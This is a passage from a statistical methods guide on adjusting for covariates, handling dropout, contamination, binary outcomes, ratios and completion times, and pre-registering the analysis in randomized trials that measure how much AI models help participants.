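where a* and b* are again the residuals from straight-line regressions of the two potential outcomes on z. With equal arms and a symmetric covariate, this equals the bias of the shared slope. With unequal arms, curvature in the scores can cause bias even if the effect has none. Suppose scores fall by 3 points per unit of z² in both arms, and 10 of 50 people have AI. The shared slope then has no leading bias, while separate slopes have a bias of 0.45 points against a standard error of 4.5. A tenth of a standard error is still harmless, but it is a reason to check the term when one arm is very small.

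An analyst can avoid bias entirely by taking the slope from data that the assignment cannot affect. If participants sat two baseline tests, Lin suggests regressing the later test on the earlier one and using that slope to adjust for the later baseline test in the trial. An analyst can also sort people into skill groups, compare the arms within each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. This method, called post-stratification, is unbiased given the number of people from each group in each arm, provided every arm includes people from every group. In the illustrative trial of 100 people, splitting at median skill would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 for regression and 2.7 for no adjustment.

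### Exact corrections and their cost

Chang, Middleton and Aronow (2021), in *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, derive formulas that remove the whole bias, including the higher-order terms, for both a shared slope and separate slopes. They split the error in the fitted slopes into several parts. One part arises because the covariates in each arm vary and covary differently from those of all participants. The analyst can calculate its contribution to the estimate because everyone's covariates are known, and can use the two arms' data to estimate the average contributions of the other parts without bias. Subtracting all these contributions gives an estimate that is unbiased at any sample size and, in large trials, has the same distribution as the uncorrected one.

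In small trials the correction can add more noise than the bias it removes. Chang and colleagues simulated trials with 24 people, 8 of them treated, and chose the covariates and outcomes to make the bias large. The table shows results for two pairs of covariates when the treatment effect varies between people but averages zero. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and standard deviation, was 0.577 without adjustment for both pairs.

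| Covariates and regression | Bias before correction | Root mean squared error before | Root mean squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, shared slope | −0.044 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| First pair, separate slopes | −0.171 | 0.754 | 0.570 |
| Second pair, shared slope | −0.237 | 0.418 | 0.459 |
| Second pair, separate slopes | 0.028 | 0.284 | 0.439 |

With the first pair, the correction made both estimates more accurate. With the second, it removed a bias of −0.237 from the shared-slope estimate but raised its standard deviation from 0.344 to 0.459, so the typical error grew. It did more harm to the separate-slopes estimate, which had hardly any bias to remove.

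The interval needs correcting too. For the second pair with separate slopes, a nominal 95 per cent interval centred on the corrected estimate, but using the original robust standard error, covered the true effect only 55 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues therefore put the corrected effect back into the regression, leave the other coefficients unchanged, recompute every residual, and calculate the HC2 standard error from the new residuals, with Welch-style degrees of freedom. This raised coverage to 93 per cent.

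For a single uplift trial with 50 or more people and one baseline test, the correction is hardly worth explaining to readers. It is more worthwhile when researchers plan to pool many small trials. Averaging 100 trials of 50 people each would cut the standard error in the earlier example from 3.4 points to 0.34, but the bias would stay at 0.12 because it depends on the size of each trial, not the total number of people.

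### Many covariates in few people

Freedman and Lin assumed that the number of covariates, p, stays fixed as the number of participants, n, grows, but Lei and Ding let p grow too in *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with a diverging number of covariates*. They show that the bias and the sampling distribution depend on leverage, which measures how unusual each person's covariates are. If everyone has similar leverage, the separate-slopes estimate keeps its usual normal distribution as long as p grows more slowly than √n. A few people with very high leverage lower that limit.

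Lei and Ding also propose a bias correction that generalises Lin's leading term. It multiplies each person's residual by their leverage, averages the products within each arm, and combines the two averages according to the sizes of the arms. The corrected estimate works with more covariates, up to about n^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

Later methods raise the limit further. Chiang and colleagues, in *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with many covariates* (2023), correct the bias by cross-fitting, which applies each slope only to people whose data were not used to estimate it. Lu, Yang and Wang say in *Debiased regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with moderately high-dimensional covariates* (2023) that this allows p to approach n^(3/4). Their own method allows p to be a fixed fraction of n. An ordinary regression with separate slopes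 estimates the covariates' variances and covariances within each arm, which is unreliable when the arm has few people per covariate. Their method instead uses the covariates of everyone in the trial, which are known, and then subtracts an estimate of the remaining bias.

Adjusting for many covariates may not improve precision. Lu and colleagues guarantee a gain over the difference in means only if p is a vanishing fraction of n, or if the covariates predict the outcomes well enough relative to p/n. A rough calculation for the shared slope, assuming normally distributed covariates, gives a similar condition. To offset the imprecision added by estimating their slopes, p covariates must explain more than about p/(n − 3) of the variation in scores. In a trial of 50 people, 17 covariates would have to explain more than 36 per cent. Tackney and colleagues found good coverage with that many covariates,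 but good coverage does not mean the estimate is precise.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Experiments Motivated by Higher-Order Influence Functions*, warn that the usual linear adjustment can be severely biased when p is large relative to n. They show that the estimator of Lu and colleagues belongs to a wider family of estimators originally developed for observational studies. Jiang and colleagues instead combine the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, with weights chosen to minimise the variance. In large samples the combined estimate is at least as precise as either one alone, because it gives more weight to the difference in means when adjustment would add more variance than it removes. But the analyst must estimate how the errors of the two estimates vary together, and the theory treats participants as a sample from a larger population.

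Cross-fitting also lets analysts replace the linear regression with any prediction method, including machine learning. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) sets out the steps. The analyst divides participants into groups called folds. For each fold, a model trained on the other folds predicts what every member would score in a given arm. The fold's estimate for that arm is the average prediction for all its members, plus the average prediction error among the members who were in the arm. The final estimate is the average of the fold estimates, weighted by fold size.

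This avoids Freedman's bias because the predictions for a fold do not depend on who in that fold received AI. *Automated, efficient and model-free inference for randomized clinical trials* (2024) proves that the estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size if the formula uses the known assignment probability, such as 0.5. The argument is more complicated when researchers fix the size of each arm in advance, because the assignments in four folds then determine how many people in the fifth have AI. A 2025 version called conditional cross-fitting deals with this by dividing each arm into folds separately, so that each fold can be treated as a separate small trial.

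A simulation in Kakehi (2026), *Regression adjustment for ratios of treatment effects in randomized experiments*, shows why conditional cross-fitting can be worth the extra work. The simulated trial has 250 people in each arm and 44 covariates, built from eight baseline characteristics, and estimates a ratio of two effects. With all 44 covariates and separate slopes, nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the truth 92.8 per cent of the time. The bias was negligible, but the standard error was too small, averaging 0.187 against an actual standard deviation of 0.201. Adding two predictions of the outcome to the 44 covariates reduced coverage to 80.7 per cent. Using the two cross-fitted predictions alone gave the same precision as the 44 covariates, with a standard deviation of 0.200, and coverage of 96.9 per cent.

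With cross-fitting, each model learns from only part of the data, which hurts most in small trials. An uplift trial with 25 people per arm has too few people for a flexible model to learn much from four-fifths of them. The estimate also depends on how the participants are randomly divided. In an application with about 2,000 households, Kakehi averaged the results over ten random divisions.

These theorems describe rates of growth, so they do not set a maximum number of covariates for a particular trial. A defensible limit is one covariate for every 20 people in the smallest arm, which gives two covariates when each arm has 50 people. In a trial with equal arms, estimating that many slopes adds about 3 per cent to the variance. The limit is well below √n in a trial of 100, and it would have allowed 12 covariates in Kakehi's simulation instead of 44. A characteristic with four categories counts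 as three covariates. Researchers with more baseline information than the limit allows can combine it into one score before they see any outcomes, for instance by averaging several tests.

### Covariates measured after assignment

All the results so far require that the treatment does not affect the covariates, a condition Lin states at the outset. Someone's age or score on a test taken before assignment meets this condition, but the number of prompts they sent or hours they worked during the trial does not.

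Shared-slope adjustment subtracts the slope times the gap between the arms' covariate means, which is harmless on average only if the gap averages zero. If access changes the covariate, the gap averages the size of that change, and the regression subtracts part of the effect.

In a hypothetical trial, access to an AI model adds 6 points on average. People in the AI arm send an average of 12 prompts, and within that arm each extra prompt is associated with half a point more. People in the internet-only arm send none. An analyst who adjusts for prompts estimates an effect of 6 − 0.5 × 12 = 0 points, because the regression compares the internet-only arm with hypothetical people who had the model and never used it.

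Such an estimate is biased for the direct effect of access, meaning the effect that does not pass through the covariate, if something else influences both the covariate and the score. Suppose access changes nobody's score but keeps people at their desks for 12 hours instead of 10. Motivated people work longer and score higher, so within each arm an extra hour goes with 3 more points, although the extra time itself does nothing. Adjusting for hours gives an estimated effect of 0 − 3 × 2 = −6 points, so access appears to lower scores. Neither giving each arm its own slope nor recruiting more people removes this bias.

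A "baseline" survey given after treatment has begun is easier to miss. If participants rate their own skill after a first session with the model, access may raise the ratings by half a point on a ten-point scale. If each point of self-rating is associated with 4 points of score, adjustment removes 2 points of the 6-point effect. A table comparing the arms at baseline is a weak safeguard, because gaps also arise by chance. Survey timestamps are more reliable. Even a test taken before the work begins can be unsafe to adjust for if people already know their arm, since those who expect help may not try as hard.

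Researchers can check whether access changes working time or the use of other tools by analysing each as an outcome, with the same comparison between arms.

### Participants who leave

Dropping participants who leave partway through the trial has a similar effect to adjusting for a variable that access changed. Those who remain are no longer a random sample of the original participants, and if access affects who stays, the arms are no longer comparable.

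In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 50 novices, who would average 40 points, and 50 experts, who would average 60. AI access changes nobody's score, so both arms would average 50 if everyone finished. But access makes the task less frustrating. Everyone in the AI arm finishes, while 20 novices in the internet-only arm give up. If those 20 are typical novices, the remaining 80 people average 52.5 points, and the difference in means is −2.5. Comparing novices with novices and experts with experts gives the correct answer of zero.

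Baseline covariates can correct the estimate in that case because leaving is unrelated to scores among people with the same experience. More often, the people who leave were doing badly. If the 20 leavers would have averaged 34 and the 30 remaining novices average 44, the difference in means is −4. The difference is also −4 among novices and zero among experts. Giving each group half the weight, as in the original arms, reduces the bias to −2. A trial ten times the size with the same pattern of leaving would produce the same estimates.

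Equal dropout rates do not rule out this bias, because the internet-only arm may lose struggling novices while the AI arm loses bored experts. Excluding people in the AI arm who never opened the model raises the same problem, because nobody can identify the people in the other arm who would not have opened it. Excluding everyone who missed a test given before assignment narrows the group the estimate applies to, but the arms remain comparable.

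The best remedy is to collect outcomes from everyone assigned, including people who stop work early. When that fails, the analyst can calculate how far the missing scores could move the result. In the last example, the 80 people left in the internet-only arm average 54. If the 20 missing scores were all 0, that arm's mean would be 43.2, and if they were all 100, it would be 63.2. The effect therefore lies between −13.2 and 6.8 points, before allowing for sampling error. The width of this range, 20 points, is the share of scores missing from that arm times the length of the scale. With one person in five missing, the analyst can conclude little about the effect without further assumptions about who left.

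### Contamination between arms

In trials with several arms, bias can remain at any sample size even if every covariate predates assignment and no participant drops out. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, show that when assignment probabilities differ between strata, a regression on arm and stratum indicators can attribute part of one treatment's effect to another.

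Suppose researchers compare the internet alone with two AI models, X and Y, and want more experts to try Y. Half the participants are novices and half are experts. Model X has no effect on anyone's score. Model Y adds 32 points for novices and nothing for experts, so its average effect is 16 points. The last column shows the error in the regression's fitted internet-only score for each group.

| Group | Internet only | Model X | Model Y | True effect of Y | Error in the fitted internet-only score |
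|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 20% | 20% | 32 | 3 points too high |
| Experts | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 | 9 points too low |

In a trial of any size, apart from sampling error, the regression credits X with 3.0 points and Y with 14.

The regression wrongly credits X with points because it assumes that Y adds the same number of points for everyone. Its estimate of 14 points for Y is too small for novices and too large for experts, so its fitted internet-only scores are too high for novices and too low for experts. In the internet-only arm, which has three novices for every expert, these errors cancel, because three novices fitted 3 points too high offset one expert fitted 9 points too low. The X arm has equal numbers of each. Its novices score 3 points below the fitted internet-only level and its experts score 9 points above it, so the arm averages 3 points above that level, and the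 regression attributes those 3 points to X.

If scores have a standard deviation of 12 within each group and arm, the robust standard error of X's effect is about 1.2 points with 1,000 participants. The estimated effect is then 2.5 standard errors from zero, so a useless model appears to help. Leaving out the stratum indicators makes the bias worse if experts score higher than novices on the internet alone. With a gap of 20 points, the difference in means puts X's effect at 5 points, because the X arm contains more experts.

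Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues distinguish contamination from Freedman's critique, which concerns how an estimate behaves in a finite trial. Contamination changes the value that the estimate approaches as the trial grows. It requires both assignment probabilities that differ between strata and a treatment effect that varies with them. If every stratum had the same 60/20/20 split, or if Y helped novices and experts equally, X's estimate would approach zero. Assignment probabilities also differ when a trial adds a newly released model halfway through recruitment, because earlier participants had no chance of getting it.

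With only one AI arm, no other treatment can contaminate the comparison, but the regression still may not estimate the average treatment effect. It weights each stratum by its size times p(1 − p), where p is the share of the stratum assigned to AI. Suppose access adds 14 points for novices and subtracts 2 for experts, and the two groups are equal in number. The average effect is 6 points. If the researchers give AI to half the novices and 80 per cent of the experts, the weights are in the ratio 0.25 to 0.16, and the regression estimate converges to 7.8 points.

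The simplest fix is to estimate each model's effect within each stratum and average the estimates, weighting by stratum size. A regression that interacts the arm indicators with centred stratum indicators does the same thing. In the example, the estimate is (0 + 0)/2 = 0 for X and (32 + 0)/2 = 16 for Y. This method recovers the average treatment effect, but the standard error can be large if a stratum has very few people in one arm.

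A more precise alternative is to compare one AI model at a time with the internet-only arm, dropping everyone assigned to the other model and keeping the stratum indicators. The estimate for X is again zero. However, the regression determines how much weight each stratum gets, and these weights can differ between the two comparisons. Here novices have 60 per cent of the weight in the comparison for X and 50 per cent in the one for Y, so the two estimates describe different mixtures of people. For researchers who want to rank the models, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the same weights for every arm. Their Stata package, multe, implements all three approaches.

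Researchers can gauge the risk before they have outcomes, because the contamination weights depend only on the assignment. In the example, the estimate of X's effect is wrong by 0.094 times the difference between Y's effect on novices and its effect on experts. A difference of 32 points gives the error of 3.0, and a difference of 8 would give 0.75.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one school puts 5 per cent of its pupils in small classes and another puts 45 per cent. Small classes have no effect, and a teaching aide raises scores by 1 in the second school only, yet the regression estimates the effect of small classes as −0.47. They then checked Project STAR, a real trial that randomised pupils within schools to small classes, classes with an aide, or ordinary classes. The effects varied enough between schools to allow a sizeable bias, but the actual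 bias was minimal because the variation was largely unrelated to the contamination weights.

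## Adjusting success rates, ratios and completion times

The results so far concern differences between mean scores, but researchers often report uplift as a success rate, a multiple or time saved. The earlier theory still covers a difference between success rates, because an arm's success rate is its mean score when each person scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Linear adjustment with a robust standard error therefore works in large trials. Many analysts use logistic regression for such outcomes instead, but its coefficient can differ from the effect they want to report, however large the trial.

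### What the logistic coefficient estimates

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1. Logistic regression, also called the logit model, assumes

log odds of success = α + τT_i + βz_i

In the logistic model, T_i equals 1 in the AI arm, so access adds τ to everyone's log odds and multiplies everyone's odds by e^τ. Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, objects that random assignment doesn't guarantee the logistic curve or the random term that the model assumes.

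Freedman shows that, even when the model is correct, τ generally differs from the quantity one would naturally expect the fitted τ to estimate. That quantity is the log odds of the success rate if everyone had access, minus the log odds of the rate if no one had.

Suppose the less skilled half of participants succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI, and the other half succeed 50 per cent of the time. Access to AI multiplies the odds of success by 4 in both groups.

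| Group | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 points | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| More skilled | 50% | 80.0% | 30.0 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 30% | 55.4% | 25.4 points | 1.8 | 2.9 |

A logistic regression that includes the skill group gives an odds ratio of 4, and one that leaves it out gives 2.9. Imbalance does not explain the difference, which appears even in a huge trial with identical proportions of skilled people in both arms. Both figures are correct, since 4 is the effect on the odds among people of a given skill level and 2.9 is the effect on the odds among everyone in the trial. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because the overall figure need not be an average of the group figures. The overall difference in success rates and the overall ratio of success rates are weighted averages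 of the corresponding group figures.

The gap arises because multiplying the odds by 4 turns a success rate q into 4q/(1 + 3q), a curve that flattens as q rises. The formula gives 63.2 per cent when applied to the overall success rate of 30 per cent, but the average over the two groups is 55.4 per cent, so applying the adjusted odds ratio to the overall rate would overstate the effect by about 8 percentage points. Freedman proves that if the odds multiplier is the same for everyone and baseline chances of success vary between people, the overall odds ratio is always closer to 1 than the individual one.

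Freedman also simulated trials in which the logit model was wrong and three-quarters of the subjects were treated. With 5,000 subjects, the coefficient averaged 1.134 when the true difference in log odds was 0.939, giving an odds ratio of 3.1 instead of 2.6. With a different covariate, the coefficient was around 3 when the true difference was near 1. In linear regression, by contrast, the bias that Freedman found shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

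In logistic regression, comparing the standard errors of the adjusted and unadjusted treatment coefficients does not show which analysis is more precise, because the two coefficients measure different effects. Freedman cites earlier work showing that leaving covariates out of a logistic regression usually lowers the variance of the treatment coefficient, the reverse of what happens in linear regression.

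### Averaging the predicted probabilities

Freedman's remedy, called standardisation or g-computation, uses the logistic regression's predictions instead of its coefficient. The analyst uses the fitted model to predict every participant's chance of success with AI, whichever arm the person was in, and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same for the internet-only condition and compares the two averages.

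Suppose that, by chance, 60 per cent of the AI arm are skilled but only 40 per cent of the internet-only arm, and that success rates within each skill group match the table. The AI arm then succeeds 60.3 per cent of the time and the internet-only arm 26 per cent, a difference of 34.3 points. The fitted model predicts success rates of 30.8 per cent for unskilled participants and 80 per cent for skilled ones with AI, and 10 and 50 per cent without it. If the arms are the same size, half of all participants are skilled, so the average predictions are 55.4 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without, and the estimated effect is the correct 25.4 points.

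Standardisation also works in large trials when the logit model is wrong. Maximum likelihood sets the coefficients so that the average prediction in each arm equals that arm's observed success rate. Random assignment makes the covariates nearly the same in both arms, so averaging the predictions over all participants instead of one arm changes the result only slightly, and this change corrects for chance imbalance. In Freedman's simulation with 5,000 subjects, the standardised estimate of the difference in log odds averaged 0.937, against a true value of 0.939. The argument doesn't hold for probit regression, a similar model, because its fitting equations match weighted averages instead of simple ones. Freedman found that the resulting error was small.

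The US FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) sets out the same procedure in six steps and describes it as reliable. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA also accepts an unadjusted primary analysis. It asks drug companies to specify in advance whether they want to estimate a conditional effect, for people with given covariates, or an unconditional one, for the whole target population. In a hypothetical example in the guidance, the odds ratio is 8.0 in each of two subgroups but 4.8 overall. A logistic coefficient estimates the conditional effect, and the FDA warns that the estimate can be hard to interpret if the model is wrong and effects differ substantially between subgroups.

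For an uplift trial, the unconditional effect is usually the better primary result, because the decision to release a model depends on how many more people would succeed with its help. Freedman also advises comparing the arms' raw success rates before fitting any model ("Cross-tabulation before regression"). If the standardised difference is far from the raw one, the analyst should be able to identify the imbalance responsible.

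### Points, risk ratios and odds ratios

Even without covariates, a change in the success rate looks larger or smaller depending on the measure. An increase from 5 to 17 per cent is a difference of 12 percentage points, a risk ratio (the ratio of the two rates) of 3.4 and an odds ratio of 3.9. The next table shows other changes with the same odds ratio.

| Internet only | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
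|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.4 points | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 79.6% | 29.6 points | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 83% | 95% | 12 points | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when success is rare in both arms. Reading an odds ratio of 3.9 as "3.9 times as likely to succeed" is nearly right in the first row and badly wrong in the last two. The risk ratio also has a weakness, which is that it depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. In the last row, the success rate rises by a factor of only 1.1, but the failure rate falls by a factor of 3.4.

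Researchers who report a multiple should therefore state which kind of ratio it is and give the two rates behind it. For example, the abstract of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes novices with AI models as "4.16× more accurate" without specifying the kind of ratio.

### Rare successes, separation and exact tests

When few people succeed, the information in a trial depends more on the number of successes than on the number of people, because a participant who is almost certain to fail reveals little about how skill affects the chance of success. Lee, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes*, simulated trials with six covariates and no treatment effect. In the larger trial, a model with eight coefficients was fitted to data with only about six successes.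 The table shows how often a test at the 5 per cent level wrongly found an effect.

| Trial | No adjustment | Standardised, usual formula | Standardised, leave-one-out | Standardised, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 2.5% succeed | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| 50 people, 25% succeed | 6.5% | 18.4% | 6.9% | 4.9% |

The usual formula fails because the residuals are too small, as in small linear regressions. Lee and colleagues instead predict each person's outcome from a model fitted to everyone else, as in HC3. The bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, also worked, but the model can be impossible to fit to some of the resamples. Adjustment added little precision in these trials. With 250 people, the standardised estimates varied slightly more than the unadjusted ones, and with 50 people their standard deviation was only 6 per cent smaller.

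Adjusting for many covariates causes similar problems even when successes are common. *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials with many covariates* (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) reports simulated trials of 200 people with 40 covariates. The logistic coefficient was biased upward. The standardised estimate was not, but its usual standard error was too small.

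In small trials, logistic regression can also suffer from separation, where the arm, the covariates or a combination of them predicts the outcome perfectly. If nobody in the internet-only arm succeeds, for example, the estimated odds ratio is infinite. Schnuerch and colleagues found separation in more than 30 per cent of some sets of simulated trials with 30 or 60 people, even though the model had only two yes-or-no covariates. The software almost always reported that it had converged, so analysts should check for implausibly large coefficients and standard errors.

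Separation affects a difference in rates less than it affects an odds ratio. If none of 20 people succeed without AI and 5 of 20 succeed with it, the difference is 25 points, even though the odds ratio has no finite estimate. Schnuerch and colleagues found that separation caused by covariates barely affected the standardised estimates. Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite, gave intervals with close to 95 per cent coverage, but it pulls predictions towards 50 per cent and so biases the estimate of a real effect towards zero.

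Fisher's exact test is a randomisation test for yes-or-no outcomes that avoids large-sample approximations. Here it gives the probability that all five successes would fall in the same arm if access changed nobody's outcome. There are 658,008 ways to choose 5 people from 40, and 15,504 of them take all five from the AI arm. Dividing 15,504 by 658,008 and doubling the result, to allow for all five falling in the other arm, gives a p-value of 0.047. With four successes instead of five, all in the AI arm, the p-value is 0.106. The test suits an uplift trial with fixed arm sizes. Hong and colleagues report Fisher p-values alongside risk differences and risk ratios.

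The Suissa–Shuster test treats the total number of successes as random, as it would be if researchers drew participants from a large population. It calculates the p-value for every possible underlying success rate and takes the largest. In the simulations by Schnuerch and colleagues, it always kept false positives below 5 per cent but had the lowest power of the ten methods, partly because it does not use covariates. The Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the arms within skill groups and combines the results, kept false positives close to 5 per cent and had more power. It is a sensible choice for a small trial whose only covariate is a skill category.

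No choice of test can make up for having too few participants. The methods that Schnuerch and colleagues compared detected a rise in the success rate from 20 to 35 per cent about 10 per cent of the time with 30 participants and about 60 per cent of the time with 150.

### Ratios with a small denominator

The risk ratio is unstable when the internet-only success rate is close to zero. Suppose 17 of 100 people succeed with AI and 5 of 100 succeed with the internet only, a risk ratio of 3.4. One fewer success in the internet-only arm would raise the ratio to 4.3, and one more would lower it to 2.8, while the difference in rates would change by only one percentage point. With no successes in that arm, the ratio is undefined. If each person in the arm has a 5 per cent chance of success, nobody succeeds in about 8 per cent of trials with 50 people in the arm and 36 per cent of trials with 20.

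The standard way to get an interval is the delta method, which treats a curved function as a straight line near the estimate. For the logarithm of a ratio of two arm means, it gives

variance ≈ V_A/Ȳ_A² + V_B/Ȳ_B²

where V_A and V_B are the squared standard errors of the means. In the example this is 0.049 + 0.190 = 0.239, and the internet-only arm contributes four-fifths of it. The 95 per cent interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.3 to 8.9. The interval for the difference runs from 3.5 to 20.5 points. If both means come from one adjusted regression, the analyst must also subtract 2C/(Ȳ_A·Ȳ_B), where C is their covariance.

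Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation. It keeps every ratio R that the data do not reject, meaning every R for which

(Ȳ_A − R·Ȳ_B)² ≤ 1.96² × (V_A + R²·V_B)

Fieller's interval here is 1.5 to 23.7. With the same success rates but fewer than 73 people in each arm, it would have no upper limit, because the internet-only rate would not be distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method assumes that the means are approximately normal, which suits average scores better than a count of five successes. The upper limit of 23.7 depends on internet-only rates below 1 per cent, which would very rarely produce five successes in 100. When successes are rare, the delta-method interval on the log scale is more realistic, but the two rates and their difference are easier to interpret than either ratio.

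Covariate adjustment for a ratio should correct each arm's mean separately. When the arms are the same size, a shared slope makes errors in the two means that cancel in a difference but not in a ratio. Suppose that in the illustrative trial the AI arm is 0.1 above average in skill, the internet-only arm is 0.1 below, and every score is 40 points lower. Separate slopes give corrected means of 16 and 10, a ratio of 1.60. A shared slope gives 15.6 and 9.6, which still differ by 6 points but have a ratio of 1.63.

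Kakehi's method for "ratios of treatment effects" compares one treatment effect with another, such as the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it produces, whereas an uplift multiple divides one arm's mean by the other's. The method could apply to an uplift trial in which some people never open the AI model. If access raises scores by 6 points on average, and 75 per cent of people with access use the model, the effect on users is 6/0.75 = 8 points, assuming that access affects scores only through use and that nobody in the other arm uses the model. This ratio also becomes unstable if the effect on use is close to zero. Kakehi's method gains precision by predicting the combined quantity that determines the ratio's variance. In an ordinary linear regression with the same covariates, this is equivalent to adjusting the two effects separately, so a trial with one baseline test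 would gain nothing from it.

### Completion times on a log scale

Completion times are usually skewed, with a few jobs taking far longer than the rest, so analysts often regress the logarithm of time on the treatment arm and covariates. A coefficient of −0.16 on the AI arm means that the average log time is 0.16 lower with AI. The geometric mean time is therefore about 15 per cent lower, since e^(−0.16) ≈ 0.85. A 20 per cent change in the time for a ten-minute job affects the geometric mean as much as a 20 per cent change for a ten-hour job, so the percentage change in the geometric mean can differ from the percentage change in total hours.

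Suppose AI lengthens nine one-hour jobs to 1.2 hours each and shortens one 20-hour job to 12 hours. The total falls from 29 hours to 22.8, a saving of 21 per cent. But the average log time rises by 0.113, so a log regression would estimate a 12 per cent slowdown. Both figures are correct, but a manager paying for the hours needs the first. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends the ratio of mean times for this reason, and calculates that METR's developer trial shows a slowdown of either 19 or 24 per cent, depending on the summary measure.

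The two measures agree if AI multiplies every completion time by the same factor. They can differ when AI changes the spread of times. If log times are normally distributed,

ratio of mean times = ratio of geometric means × e^((σ_A² − σ_B²)/2)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of log time in the two arms. If AI leaves the geometric mean unchanged but raises the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.9, total hours rise by 25 per cent. A robust standard error does not help, because the unequal spread changes what the coefficient means for total time.

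*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a trial of 93 developers, who took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. That is a reduction of 16 per cent, but the estimated reduction from regressions on log time was 21 to 26 per cent. The unadjusted difference in log times was statistically significant (p = 0.038). In minutes, the reported standard errors of the two means, 9.3 and 8.1, imply a 95 per cent interval for the saving of −6 to 42. The evidence that AI reduced the typical time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced total time. The printed mean log times, 4.6 with AI and 4.3 without, appear to be swapped, since they would make the AI arm slower.

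An analyst who wants the change in total hours can run a linear regression on hours or a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the mean instead of the mean of the logarithm. Lijo recommends Poisson regression for adjusted ratios. The Poisson coefficient avoids the logistic coefficient's problem because, without interactions, each person's predicted time with AI is the same multiple of their predicted time without it, so the ratio of the average predictions equals that multiple. The times need not follow a Poisson distribution, but the standard error should be robust.

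Some people never finish the task, and leaving them out can cause the same bias as dropout. Hong and colleagues report restricted mean time, which counts everyone's time up to a fixed limit. For molecular cloning, the mean was 94 per cent of the limit with the internet only and 95 per cent with AI. When most people reach the limit without finishing, we can learn little from this measure about how much longer they would have needed.

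Time saved may also come from checking the work less carefully. Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an undetected error. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but three more tasks per hundred have an undetected error, it saves time overall only when an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

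## Fixing the analysis in advance and reporting it

The error rates and intervals so far assume that the analyst chose the method before seeing the scores. An analyst who runs several regressions and reports the one with the most striking result is doing a specification search, which makes the reported p-value too small. Lin considers this danger and the loss of transparency the strongest reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates, ahead of Freedman's statistical objections. Lin calls the difference in means the "hands above the table" estimate, because readers can see that it did not come from a search.

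### How a search inflates false positives

Suppose access to AI changes nobody's score in a large trial with two equal arms. The researchers recorded four baseline characteristics: a test score, years of education, experience with AI, and age. These are uncorrelated with one another, and each explains 10 per cent of the variation in scores. An analyst can adjust for any combination of the four, including none, which makes 16 possible regressions. Any one regression chosen in advance gives a significant result 5 per cent of the time.

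The 16 estimates differ because the arms differ by chance on each characteristic. If the AI arm happens to be better educated but less experienced with AI, an analyst hoping for a positive effect can adjust for experience and leave education out. In units of the unadjusted standard error, each estimate is

√0.6·X_0 + √0.1·(sum of X_j over the characteristics left out)

Here X_0 to X_4 are independent standard normal variables. X_0 comes from the part of the scores that no characteristic explains, and each of the others comes from the imbalance in one characteristic. The standard error of each estimate, in the same units, is √(1 − 0.1m), where m is the number of characteristics in the regression. The chance that at least one of the 16 estimates lies more than 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero is between 14 and 15 per cent. With one characteristic and two regressions, the chance is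 about 6.5 per cent.

Neither expression contains the number of participants, so a larger trial does not help, although it does reduce Freedman's bias. The problem can arise even if the analyst does not intend to mislead anyone, because each of the 16 regressions is easy to defend.

An analyst can choose the outcome, the exclusions and the scale as well as the covariates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project that reanalysed published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Of the reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original qualitative conclusion, but only 34 per cent closely matched the original estimate.

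### What to fix before anyone sees an outcome

The remedy is a dated analysis plan, written in advance. Lin quotes Jas Sekhon, who worked with Freedman, as saying that Freedman objected to adjustment "being done without taste and judgment", not to adjustment itself. Sekhon thought such a plan would have eased some of Freedman's concerns. The table lists the choices for the plan, with defaults that follow from the earlier sections.

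| Choice | What to write down | Default for an uplift trial with one baseline test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The outcome, its scale and the people the average covers | Difference in mean score or success rate among everyone assigned |
| Unit of assignment | What the researchers randomise, any strata, and the chance of each arm | The person |
| Covariates | Each one by name, how to score it and when to collect it | The baseline test, taken before assignment |
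| Estimator | The exact regression | Shared slope for two equal arms, otherwise separate slopes |
| Standard error | The version, the degrees of freedom and any clustering | HC3, or HC2 with Welch's degrees of freedom |
| Contrasts | Which arms to compare, in what order and at what significance level | One primary comparison |
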